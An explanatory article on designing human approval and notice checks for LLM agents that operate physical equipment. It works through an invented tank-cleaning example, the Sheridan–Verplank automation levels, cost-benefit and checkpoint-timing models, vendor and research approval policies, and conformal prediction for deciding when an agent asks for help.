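# Human checks on autonomous agents that control physical equipment step by step

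## Agents, control systems and the people who watch them

An agent is software that chooses and issues a series of actions towards a goal. Many agents are now built on large language models (LLMs), which produce text and code in response to written requests. Most agents act only on other software, such as by sending e-mails, editing files or filling in databases. A smaller group acts on physical equipment such as X-ray instruments, particle accelerators and process plant, where their commands move motors, open valves and change temperatures. The people who run this equipment must decide how much of the agents' work to check, both before a task starts and while it runs.

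The operator is the person responsible for the equipment, who can approve or refuse an action, stop the equipment or take over by hand. Each step in a task is one action, or a short group of actions, with a definite result that someone can check before the next step begins. Commands are either reads, which only observe the equipment, or writes, which change its state.

In an invented example, a food factory wants an agent to clean a mixing tank between two batches, a job with eight steps.

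| Step (invented example) | What the agent does | Result that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the level, the temperature and the valve positions | The readings match the tank |
| 2 | Closes the valves between the tank and the production line | Both valves are shut |
| 3 | Drains the leftover product to waste | The tank is empty |
| 4 | Rinses the tank with cold water | The drain water runs clear |
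| 5 | Fills the tank with caustic solution and heats it to 70 °C | Level and temperature are right |
| 6 | Circulates the hot solution for 30 minutes | Flow and temperature held for the full time |
| 7 | Drains the caustic solution and rinses again | The rinse water contains no caustic |
| 8 | Reopens the production valves | The tank is back in service |

### The layers between the agent and the equipment

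The agent acts on the tank through a control system, the ordinary software and hardware that carries out commands and keeps equipment at its set values (here, 70 °C). Interlocks sit between the control system and the equipment. An interlock is an automatic rule outside the agent that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a required condition is not met. Where the hazards are serious, engineers add a separate protection system with its own sensors and shutoff devices, so that it still works when the control system has failed.

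Industrial engineers often number the layers from the bottom up, using the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, puts sensors and valves at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the screens from which operators run a single process at level 2, systems for the whole site at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5.

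Research facilities layer their controls in much the same way. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, the agent works through a tool server, a program that offers it a fixed set of operations. The tool server passes commands to the control software, and the hardware has its own limits and protection. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should treat an agent as a "fallible operator" and never as a safety controller. They say instructions in a prompt are not a safety boundary, because the model may misapply them. They argue that travel ranges, speed limits and forbidden combinations of settings belong in the firmware or the control software, or failing that, in fixed code in the tool server.

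At step 5 of the invented cleaning job, the agent calls an operation named "heat tank" with one number, 70. The tool server checks that the number is between 20 and 80 and that nobody else has control of the tank, then writes 70 to the channel that holds the temperature set value. On the way, the command may cross a gateway, a separate computer that allows all reads but only allows writes on listed channels. Du and colleagues favour separating reads from writes at the gateway, because no change to the agent's code can alter the separation there. The controller compares the set value with the measured temperature several times a second and opens the steam valve. An interlock keeps that valve shut while the liquid is below the heating coil. If all of these safeguards fail, the protection system cuts off the steam when its own thermometer reads 90 °C.

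Fixed limits stop values that are never right, but not a permitted value that is wrong today. The tool server rejects an agent's request for 700 °C, but a request for 78 °C passes every layer, even on a day when the residue in the tank burns on at 75 °C. Much of what a human check can add is catching permitted values that are wrong under the day's conditions.

Measurements travel the other way, from the equipment to the agent. A probe in the tank wall turns temperature into an electrical signal, the controller converts the signal into a number, and the supervisory system stores the number and shows it on the operator's screen. The tool server fetches the number and passes it to the agent as text. If old product has crusted over the probe, the reading is several minutes old or two channels have been mixed up, the agent still receives an ordinary-looking number. Mix-ups are easy to imagine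 in a large system. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, report more than 230,000 channels in the control system of the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in Berkeley where their agent runs experiments. Independent verification can catch such errors because a person or sensor checks the equipment's actual state without relying on the agent's account.

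### Planning agents and trained controllers

The split between a computer that deals with people and computers that run the process is older than LLMs. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes it for remote manipulators and power plants. An upper computer communicates with the operator in human terms, while lower computers close the fast loops between sensor and motor. The paper gives the human supervisor six jobs: plan, teach the lower computers what to do, monitor them, discover when they fail or finish, intervene, and learn from experience. An LLM agent takes over much of the first two. It writes the plan and the code that carries it out, and the person who used to write them now reviews them.

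A trained controller occupies the lower position. This model repeatedly takes in sensor readings and outputs new setpoints, without any plan in words. The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia runs controllers of this kind. Smaller models sit lower still, in some modern industrial controllers, where CISA notes that they detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state.

Planning agents and controllers need different checks. A planning agent produces a plan that a person can read before any equipment moves, and its task has perhaps eight or twenty steps. A controller that adjusts a valve once a second makes 86,400 adjustments a day, too many for anyone to approve one by one, so people test it beforehand, limit its range and watch the results. CISA points out that LLM engineers usually build in some randomness, so a planning agent given the same request the next day can produce a different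 plan, which the earlier approval does not cover.

The two kinds can overlap. A planning agent may write a script that loops through dozens of settings by itself, so one approval covers many changes to the equipment.

### How far such agents are in use in 2026

In the open literature, research facilities have gone furthest with these agents. Du and colleagues describe a move from demonstrations towards production use, drawing on their own agents at two X-ray instruments as well as agents that search logbooks and analyse data. They build these systems themselves, and their account is not a comprehensive survey. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review, describes a similar shift to deployed pipelines during 2025 and 2026. Some of its strongest examples do not involve controlling hardware, such as the agents at the BESIII particle experiment that complete more than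 90% of their data-analysis workflows. For direct action on accelerators or reactors, the review treats human approval of safety-critical actions as mandatory. Outside the laboratory, NASA has driven its Perseverance rover along routes that a language model planned.

Industry appears to be well behind. According to CISA, LLMs are typically used in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant, while trained predictive models are used in the layers that run it. An LLM agent that controls an accelerator's magnets is therefore unusual. Survey data are scarce and come from interested parties. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarizes a survey that two security vendors helped fund. It reports that 5.0% of respondents had an agent in production, but for the cybersecurity of industrial systems rather than for running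 a plant. The more relevant finding for human checks is that only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

### Why equipment is harder to supervise than office software

Product that has gone down the drain in step 3 of the invented job can't be recovered, whereas a deleted file can usually be restored from a backup. Even a mistake that breaks nothing can cause a long delay. Hellert and colleagues report that any interruption of the beam at the Advanced Light Source typically delays dozens of experiments by at least 30 minutes, and sometimes by several hours.

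Equipment also keeps running while people think. A tank heated by steam gets hotter while the operator reads the agent's request, whereas a draft e-mail stays a draft until someone sends it. The time to harm is the time between a wrong action and the point when nobody can prevent the damage. It may be hours for a slow leak and well under a second for a particle beam. If it is shorter than the time a person needs to notice and react, having someone watch gives no protection. Delays in the equipment also affect measurement. The magnets in the Berkeley experiment needed five seconds to settle after each new setting, and a reading taken sooner describes equipment that is still changing.

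Stopping the equipment does not always make it safe. A safe state is a condition in which the equipment can remain without causing harm, and the equipment may need to keep running to stay in one. A hot reactor, for example, can overheat if its cooling pump stops. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance on a fallback, which is what the equipment does when a check fails, a message gets lost or nobody answers.

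Each step also starts from the state that earlier steps left behind. If a valve in step 2 of the invented job stays slightly open, step 5 sends caustic solution into the production line. Every command in step 5 is correct, so a reviewer who looks only at that step will find nothing wrong. Other people's commands can cause the same problem, so Du and colleagues want a common lock on each instrument to prevent an agent, a script and a person at a screen from all controlling it at once.

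Finally, the agent relies entirely on messages. Sensor readings can be wrong, and replies can go missing. A request that gets no reply may still have gone through, as Du and colleagues warn, so software that resends it could fill the tank twice.

### Levels of automation, and why a whole task should not get just one

The standard vocabulary for dividing work between person and computer comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. People at the time tended to speak of a system as either automated or not. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the subject, the two engineers proposed a scale to counter that habit. It has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Agents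 on physical equipment mostly fall in the middle:

- Level 4: the computer suggests one course of action, and the person carries it out or does not.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts, and then necessarily informs the person.

The most important boundary on the scale runs between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the agent waits for a person to approve the step, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person watching intervenes. If the operator of the invented tank is on the telephone when step 5 comes up, the tank stays cold at level 5 and heats up at level 6. Engineers build level 5 with a confirmation gate, which stops the agent until someone has approved a named step.

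Requiring human approval suits equipment that can safely wait, but it is not always the safer arrangement. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022), a paper on software for executive coaching, borrows an example from aviation. A ground-proximity warning, at level 4, tells the pilot to pull up, but pilots often perform worse in that moment, and a slow response means a crash. Automatic collision avoidance, at level 7, takes control if the pilot does not, which is safer than waiting for a person when the ground is seconds away.

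The most useful criticism of the scale is that one number cannot describe a system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revises it by assigning a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The coaching software, for example, gathers and analyses information at level 10 but leaves decisions and actions to the human coach at level 1. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further, calling the single scale "mind-limiting" because a design can combine a great deal of automation with a great deal of human control.

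For physical tasks, the level of automation also needs to be set step by step. If the whole invented cleaning job ran at level 5, the operator would have to approve all eight steps, including a harmless thermometer reading in step 1. By step 8, where leftover caustic could reach the next batch of food, the approvals may have become routine. If the whole job ran at level 7 and the agent drained the wrong tank, the operator would find out only after the product was gone. It is more sensible to mix the levels. The agent reads freely in step 1, waits for approval before it drains anything in step 3, and runs the half-hour circulation in step 6 while the operator watches with a stop button in reach. The agent still does nearly all of the work, but the operator controls the steps that cannot be undone. Sheridan and Verplank's scale names these settings but gives no rule for choosing among them,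 and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* makes clear that they never meant it as a guide to design.

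## Deciding which steps need a human check

Someone has to decide where each step begins and ends before setting its level of automation. The agent receives a task as a single request, such as "clean the tank", and carries it out by sending the equipment dozens of commands. Neither the request nor the individual command is a good unit for a human check. The request doesn't spell out the actions an operator would be approving, and an operator who checks every command has to judge "open valve 14" without knowing its purpose.

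It is useful to start a new step where the danger changes. In the earlier version of the invented cleaning job, step 5 filled the tank with caustic solution and heated it, so an operator had to accept or refuse plain water, a corrosive chemical and a heater all together. It also helps to start a new step just before any irreversible action, because this gives the agent a natural place to stop. A loop, such as a script that tries twenty temperatures between 60 °C and 80 °C, counts as one step and takes the grade of its most dangerous temperature.

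Divided this way, the caustic wash alone takes eight steps. From here on, we use a second version of the invented job, in which someone has already drained and rinsed the tank and the recipe calls for 80 °C. The agent (1) confirms that the tank is empty and its hatch is shut, (2) sets the valves, (3) fills the tank with 1,000 litres of water, (4) starts the circulation pump, (5) adds the caustic cleaner, (6) heats the liquid to 80 °C, (7) circulates it for 30 minutes, and (8) cools and drains it.

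### Grading a step

People who work with dangerous equipment had to pick out the steps that matter long before software agents existed. Chelan PUD, a public utility in Washington State, trains its staff to look for critical steps, meaning actions that cause "immediate, irreversible, and/or intolerable harm" when done badly. The training is part of an approach called human performance improvement, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) takes largely from commercial nuclear power.

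That definition covers time to harm, reversibility and severity, but its "and/or" makes it broad. Sending an e-mail is immediate and irreversible, and an operator who had to approve every such action would have time for little else. To decide when to interrupt someone, an engineer has to consider the grades together, along with how visible an error would be.

Severity is the worst result that can still happen with the interlocks and the protection system working. Three grades are enough for the tank. A minor result means losing up to an hour or a few hundred euros, a costly one means a spoiled batch or a lost day of production, and a grave one could injure somebody. Reads need a grade too. A wrong reading moves nothing by itself, but it can lead directly to a harmful write, so a read takes the severity of whatever follows from it.

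Reversibility is hard to define for physical equipment. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a page of instructions for a product that lets companies build agents for industrial operations, defines an action as reversible if someone can undo it "without a second operation and without a lasting consequence". Taken literally, this rules out nearly every command that changes the equipment's state, since closing a wrongly opened valve is a second operation. The two questions that HiveMQ attaches to the definition are more useful. They ask how long it takes to restore the previous state and whether anything else acts on the result in the meantime. For example, sending water into the wrong pipe is reversible only until someone starts the pump.

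The grade for time to harm depends on the equipment and on how quickly the person on shift can respond. Ten minutes is plenty for someone at the screen but perhaps not enough for someone across the site whose phone is in a locker.

An error is visible if a reading or an alarm reveals it before it causes harm, without anyone having to go and look. For example, a pump that moves no liquid shows up as zero flow. But a valve stuck slightly open may still appear closed on the screen, in which case the agent will mistakenly report that step 2 succeeded. Telling the operator about the step does not expose this kind of error.

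### From grades to a decision

A step may need a person's approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), only notice to a person (level 7), or no human check, in which case the agent just leaves a record. The grades combine as follows.

| Worst result | Can someone undo the harm cheaply, or see the error and stop it in time? | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Either way | None |
| Costly | Yes | Notice only |
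| Costly | No | Approval |
| Grave | Either way | Approval |

The middle column depends on speed, visibility and reversibility. For a step that could have a costly, irreversible result, notice is enough only if the result would develop slowly and in plain view. The step needs approval if the harm would arrive before anyone could react to a notice, or if the notice would be wrong because the error stayed hidden.

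Approval can sometimes come after the step itself. A hidden error can stay harmless for a while, and the best time for a person to check is the last moment before it can cause harm. Waiting until then also lets one interruption cover several steps. The rules give this result for the invented job.

| Step (invented example) | Worst result | Can someone undo it? | Time to harm | Would the error show? | Human check |
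|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the tank is empty and its hatch shut | Grave: someone is still inside when the water comes in | No | Minutes after step 3 begins | No, a hatch switch can't detect a person | Approval, after a look inside |
| 2. Set the valves | Grave: caustic reaches the food line | Yes, until step 5 | About 20 minutes | Poorly | Approval, together with step 5 |
| 3. Fill with 1,000 litres of water | Minor: water on the floor | Yes | Minutes | Yes | None |
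| 4. Start the circulation pump | Minor: a worn seal, because the pump ran dry until the interlock stopped it | No | Under a minute | Yes, as zero flow | None |
| 5. Add caustic cleaner | Grave: caustic burns someone or reaches the food line | No | Seconds | Poorly | Approval |
| 6. Heat to 80 °C | Costly: residue burns on to the tank wall | No | Over half an hour | Yes | Notice only |
| 7. Circulate for 30 minutes | Costly: the tank stays dirty and spoils the next batch | Yes, by washing again | Hours | Yes, in the flow and temperature record | Notice only |
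| 8. Cool and drain | Costly: hot caustic goes down the wrong drain | No | Seconds | Too late | Approval, before the drain valve opens |

The operator has to stop the job three times in eight steps. Step 1 is only a read, so a policy of letting the agent read freely would have missed the most dangerous moment of all. (Approval here comes on top of the ordinary practice of locking off the water supply before anyone climbs into a tank, and does not replace it.)

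Steps 2 and 5 share an approval because a wrongly set valve can do no harm until there is caustic in the tank. The twenty minutes is the time it takes to fill the tank at 50 litres a minute. Plain water circulates through the pipes before the agent asks to add caustic, so a leaking valve would show up as a falling water level while only water could spill on the floor.

Notice is enough for step 6 only because water heats slowly. Raising 1,000 litres from 20 °C to 80 °C takes about 250 megajoules, or about 40 minutes with a 100-kilowatt heater. An operator who knows that today's residue burns on at 75 °C has most of that time to read the message and object. With a heater ten times as powerful, the water would reach 75 °C in under four minutes, so the same command would need approval.

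Step 8 still contains two actions that need different grades. The agent should cool the liquid without asking, since cooling is harmless, but keep the drain valve shut until a person approves, since draining can't be undone.

Other people could defend different grades for the same tank. For instance, a factory whose tank has a heat-sensitive lining would give step 6 a higher grade. Writing the grades down at least lets people debate specific grades.

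### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent carries out each of the eight steps correctly 99% of the time, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance of a faultless run is then 0.99⁸, or about 92%. A factory that washes one tank on each of 250 working days would have about 19 flawed runs a year. To get 99% of runs right, the agent would need to carry out each step correctly 99.87% of the time, which is one error in about 800 steps.

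Success is much less likely on longer tasks or with weaker agents. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task only 35% of the time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that this is close to the roughly 30% that agents scored on benchmarks of multi-step office and computer tasks. Those benchmarks tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old, but the same calculation applies to any model.

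The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors probably have shared causes. The U.S. Department of Energy handbook attributes human error to people's tools, tasks and surroundings rather than to chance, and the same probably applies to agents. If somebody has swapped two channels in the agent's list, every step that uses either channel will go wrong. When errors cluster like this, more runs have no errors, but the runs that do go wrong have more of them.

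A check midway through keeps earlier errors from carrying over into later steps. If the operator verifies everything after step 4 and corrects any errors, the remaining four steps have a 96% chance of going well. But this calculation counts a puddle of water and a tankful of misdirected caustic as one error each, so it supports having some checks without showing where to put them.

### When a check pays for itself

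For costly steps, a short calculation can settle whether a check is worth having. Let p be the chance that the agent is about to do something harmful at this step, L the loss if it does, d the chance that the operator catches it, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L on every run. With one, the operator removes the share d of that loss and the factory pays c, so the total becomes p × (1 − d) × L + c. The check pays when

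p × d × L > c

Take the draining in step 8. Say the agent gets this step wrong once in 100 runs, and one in five of those errors sends hot caustic down the wrong drain. That makes p 1 in 500. If the accident costs 50,000 euros in clean-up and lost production, the expected loss without a check is 100 euros a run. An operator who catches 90% of harmful requests saves 90 euros a run, and one who catches 14% saves 14 euros. At 60 euros an hour for the operator and the idle tank, the good check is worth up to 90 minutes and the bad one up to 14. (How often people really catch such errors is a matter for measurement, which comes later.)

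Even the bad check saves more than it costs if it takes two minutes, but with d at 0.14 it still leaves the factory with an expected loss of 86 euros per run, compared with 10 euros when d is 0.9. The two checks look identical in the written procedure, and a manager who sees an approval step there may well assume that it has dealt with the risk.

Nobody knows p exactly, particularly for a new agent, but the rule can also be used to find the value of p above which a check is worth its cost. A 5-euro check is worthwhile when p is above 1 in 9,000 if the operator catches 90% of errors, or above 1 in 1,400 if the operator catches 14%. Engineers who can't estimate an error rate to the nearest tenth of a percent can often still tell whether it is above or below such a threshold.

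L should include only the losses that the check can still prevent, so the check on an irreversible step has to come before the step. The cost c should include both the time spent reading and the good steps that a nervous operator refuses. The rule also averages over many runs, which is reasonable for spoiled batches but a poor way to decide when a person is inside a tank, so grave steps go to approval without this calculation.

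### Each extra check weakens the others

The formula treats d as a fixed property of the operator, so it seems to justify every check whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In practice, d depends on how many requests the operator gets. HiveMQ, a vendor, warns its customers that a constant stream of requests can reduce the attention each one receives. It gives no data, but the consequences are easy to work out.

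Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the three approvals in the tank job guards against an expected loss of 100 euros a run, and that each of the other five steps has an expected loss of 1 euro. With three approvals and a catch rate d of 0.9, the operator prevents 270 euros of loss a run. Now the factory adds approvals for the other five steps. If d stays at 0.9, the operator prevents another 4.50 euros of loss a run. If d falls to 0.6 because most requests now concern low-risk steps such as filling a tank with water, the operator prevents only 183 euros of loss, and the factory is 87 euros a run worse off before paying for anyone's time.

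The checks break even at a catch rate of about 0.885, so adding five checks on harmless steps does more harm than good if it lowers the operator's catch rate by just two percentage points. An engineer who wants to add an approval should therefore count the loss of attention at existing approvals among its drawbacks. When the stakes differ this much between steps, that loss is likely to be the largest drawback.

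### What Zhou and colleagues found about timing

The cost rule applies to one step at a time, but Zhou and colleagues worked out where to put checks in a whole sequence of steps, for agents that act on computer screens. They first watched eight people use three existing agents in 40 trials, on jobs such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the history from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

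The model turns this routine into expected time. If the user last verified the task at step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C + P × B(j) + Σ q(m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m) + B(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the result at step j, and P is the chance that every step since i went right. B(j) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task from step j. The sum covers every step m where the first error might have happened, and q(m) is the chance that it happened there. D(m) is the time to search the history as far as m, F(m) is the time to explain the correction, and R(m) is the time for the agent to redo steps m to j. After that, the user carries on from the last good step, m − 1. The task always ends with a check, so the program starts there and works backwards, finding the best next checkpoint from each possible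 starting point.

Checks end up close together where the agent is unreliable and far apart where confirming takes a long time. In a simulated 16-step task with four weak steps in the middle (75% accuracy), the checks clustered around those steps. When the researchers gave every step the same accuracy and varied it, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step at 70% or below, and a single check at the end at 99%.

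They then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent with fixed speed and accuracy filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's checkpoints, plus a seventh trial that contained no error. With the checkpoints, the average time fell 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time, and they spent less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work.

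Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent erred early and by about 2% when it erred in the middle, but added 4.5% when it erred late. All six paired trials contained an error by design. With an agent that seldom errs, the checks would save users less time and might slow them down.

For physical tasks, the result supports early checks, as does the grading of the tank for steps 1 and 2. The schedule itself doesn't transfer, because the model considers only time and assumes the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. At 99% accuracy per step, the schedule would let the agent run the whole cleaning job before asking the operator to confirm, when the caustic had already gone down the drain. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm and compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work.

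The model differs from equipment control in two other important ways. At a checkpoint in the model, the user reviews what the agent has done, whereas a person approving an equipment step has to review what the agent is about to do. Reviewing the work after step 4 would not reveal that the agent plans to add ten times too much caustic in step 5. The model also assumes that users who look for an error always find it, so d is 1. In the researchers' first study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of these, they had noticed that something was off but expected the agent to correct itself later, so they overlooked where it had first gone wrong.

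Replacing the redo time with a money loss, as the researchers suggest for later versions, would solve part of this problem. It would also make the placement of checkpoints matter more than their number. In the researchers' simulations, randomly placed checkpoints did nearly as well as optimized ones, as long as there were the right number. That is plausible for on-screen tasks, where redoing any lost step takes about the same 10 or 20 seconds. In the tank, three approvals at steps 3, 4 and 7 would be close to useless.

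### Policies in use

The simplest policy is to require a person's approval for every write, as the accelerator agent at the Advanced Light Source does. Steps don't need grading, so nobody can grade one wrongly, which is an advantage when a new agent controls expensive equipment. In the tank job, the agent would have to wait for approval at six of the eight steps, including filling the tank with plain water. It would not have to wait at step 1, when a person might be in the tank, because that step writes nothing.

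A threshold reduces the number of requests for approval. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform for beamlines, the stations around an X-ray source where scientists run their experiments. Its agent can move motors and launch scans on request. It must ask the operator a yes-or-no question in the chat window before it moves a motor further than a set distance, which staff can adjust, or makes a destructive change to a running experiment, such as aborting and resetting it. Smaller moves go ahead without a question, and the platform records every action in a logbook with the name of the logged-in user.

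Distance is a sensible proxy for severity when the main danger is driving one piece of equipment into another, but an imperfect one. A two-millimetre move next to a detector can do more damage than a twenty-centimetre move in free space, and a threshold on single moves does not limit the total from many small ones in the same direction. In the tank job, a rule requiring a check for any addition of more than 500 litres would stop the agent before it added the harmless 1,000 litres of water but let it add 20 litres of concentrated caustic unchecked.

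A threshold on move size also won't catch the wrong motor making a move of the right size. In a session on 4 May 2026, a scientist asked the Lightfall agent to build a control panel for moving samples. The agent matched one of the requested axes to the wrong device and didn't flag the match as doubtful. The scientist noticed the error, and nothing was damaged as far as the account shows, but a short move with that control would have stayed under any reasonable limit.

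Pandolfi and colleagues claim only that the confirmation prompts reduce inadvertent mistakes. Device controllers and separate hardware protection guard against damage and injury. The platform has been in testing at a single beamline since early 2026, and its developers say they do not yet have a policy on when the agent may act unattended that has been tested against deliberate attempts to break it.

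Commercial products tend to use risk tiers. In HiveMQ's *Act on Data*, each type of action has a tier: low for logging an observation, medium for sending an alert, high for writing to a production database and critical for stopping a production line. Each tier has a suggested "lane", of which there are three. Low-tier actions run automatically, medium-tier actions go to a supervised lane, and high and critical actions go to a controlled lane, where the agent waits for explicit approval. HiveMQ tells customers never to relax the controlled lane for critical actions. The product that includes these agents is still in public preview, so the details may change. They describe what the software does and give no evidence of how well it works.

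Actions in the supervised lane can go ahead without a person's approval. If nobody replies, the agent does whatever the customer has chosen for that case, and by default it carries out the action after five minutes. This default is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which gives a person limited time to veto an action, rather than level 5, which requires approval. Until a customer sets up approvals, a new agent executes every action immediately.

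The larger weakness of tiers is that they are assigned to types of action rather than to individual steps. One type in HiveMQ's list is a general command to a device. If the factory sends all its commands to the tank that way, opening the water valve and opening the caustic valve start out in the same tier. HiveMQ recognizes the problem and advises customers to consider each action's reversibility and widest possible effect before they choose a lane. The software also lets them override the lane for a single action. The advice is sound, but it leaves customers to grade the steps themselves.

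The critical tier also shows that a step's grade may not reflect the danger of not taking it. HiveMQ's sample configuration makes an agent wait up to ten minutes for permission to stop a production line, and cancels the stop if no one answers. That suits a line where stopping for a false alarm costs more than making a few more faulty products. For the tank, an agent that noticed caustic on the floor would have to leave the pump running while it waited for a reply. Stopping the pump should have its own grade, based on comparing the worst result of not stopping with the worst result of stopping unnecessarily. In this job, it should need no approval.

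## Whether an agent can judge for itself when to ask

An engineer sets an approval point at a fixed step, so the agent asks there however easy or hard the job is that day. In the invented cleaning job, the agent asks for approval every morning before it adds caustic, but it starts the pump without asking on the one morning when the shift log mentions a cracked seal. An agent that asked only when it was unsure could ask at the difficult steps instead. It might also ask less often, which would save the operator's attention for the requests that matter.

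Engineers then need some measure of how unsure the agent is. They can tell the model to state whether it is certain, but they can't control how often it will be wrong when it says it is certain. They can also score the agent's options using the probability that a language model computes for each possible next word. These raw probabilities are unreliable, since a model may give 90% to answers that are right only 70% of the time.

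Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a rule with a known error rate by checking them against examples people have already solved. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with an LLM. The paper's opening example is a robot asked to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

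### Turning scores into questions

The model first writes four possible next actions, A to D, and the software adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then gets the list back as a multiple-choice question, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring letters works better than scoring sentences because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities simply for having more words.

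People then collect n examples of the situations the agent will face and mark the right option in each. For every example, the software records the score s that the model gave to the right option and computes 1 − s, which is large when the model rated the right option poorly. It sorts these n values from smallest to largest and picks out the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the error rate that the operator will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If that value is q, the agent retains every option that scores at least 1 − q. When exactly one option remains, the agent goes ahead with it. Otherwise it shows the person the remaining options and asks which one to take.

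Suppose the factory has 19 solved examples from the tank and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th of the 19 values belongs to the example with the second-lowest score. If the three lowest scores are 0.12, 0.22 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.22.

| Option (invented example) | Score for "add the caustic" | Score for "add the cleaner" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Add 20 litres of caustic | 0.81 | 0.46 |
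| B. Add 20 litres of acid cleaner | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| C. Add 20 litres of disinfectant | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| D. Add more water | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Options that reach 0.22 | A | A and B |
| What the agent does | Adds the caustic | Asks which cleaner to use |

The threshold works because, if the new case is just like the 19 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20. The threshold excludes the right option only when that score comes last or second to last, which happens 2 times in 20. That chance is the same however bad the model's scores are. A poor model produces a low threshold, so more options pass and the agent asks more often.

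Losing the right option is dangerous when a single wrong option remains, because the agent then acts without asking. If two wrong options remain, the agent still asks, and a person who sees no right answer can stop the job.

Small error rates require many solved examples. With 19 examples, the lowest possible ε is 5%. At 1%, k would be 20, but there is no 20th value, so the agent has to keep every option and always ask. Reaching 1% takes at least 99 examples, and reaching 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999.

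The error rate is also an average over all the sets of examples people might have collected. With 19 examples and a target of 90%, about one set in twelve gives a threshold that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and set the threshold low enough to meet their target with 99% probability. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

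A 90% rate at each step falls to 43% for all eight steps together, if the steps are independent. The ranking argument also fails within a run, because what the agent does at one step changes what it sees at the next, so the steps are not interchangeable examples.

Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a complete run as one example. For each solved run, they take the lowest score that the right action received at any step, and they calculate the threshold from these lowest scores. In a new run, the agent applies this threshold at every step. It keeps the right action from start to finish if that action's lowest score clears the threshold, which happens in 90% of runs.

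The drawback is that the agent asks more questions. The lowest of eight scores is generally lower than a single score, so the threshold might drop from 0.22 to 0.08. The agent would then keep both caustic and acid as options for the first request in the table, and ask which to use even though the instruction named the caustic.

### What happened on real robots

Ren and colleagues ran most of their tests with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023 that is now several generations old. In a simulator, a robot arm followed vague instructions such as "put the yellow block next to the green bowl", where the user had a particular side in mind. With a target success rate of 85%, the method stayed closer to the target overall than any of the alternatives. One alternative, having the model label itself certain or uncertain, did well at some success rates but did not let the user choose the rate.

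On real hardware, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. The target success rate was a modest 75%. The arm completed 74% of its trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, even though the job was very short. A simpler rule, which adds up the raw scores until they reach a chosen total, succeeded about as often and asked in every trial.

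A second robot moved objects around an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. It chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, presumably because a robot can choose the right plan and still mishandle the object. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% under the simpler rule.

When the researchers used GPT-3.5 only for the planning, the success rate hardly changed, but the planner asked a question in 86% of trials. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained, so the method needed extra questions to compensate. A current model should therefore need fewer questions to reach the same target if its scores separate good options from bad ones more clearly.

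### Where the guarantee fails

The ranking argument assumes that the live case and the solved ones are interchangeable, as if the live case had been picked at random from among them all. At a plant, this stops being true whenever something changes, such as when the factory starts making a stickier product, replaces a pump or buys caustic of a different strength. The threshold stays the same, and the agent's scores may not show that its error rate has risen.

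Even when nothing changes, the error rate is an average over easy and dangerous cases. If 20 of every 1,000 requests involve a serious hazard, an agent could get all 20 wrong and still meet an ε of 2%. Engineers could calibrate on hazardous cases alone, but a well-run factory has few solved examples of them.
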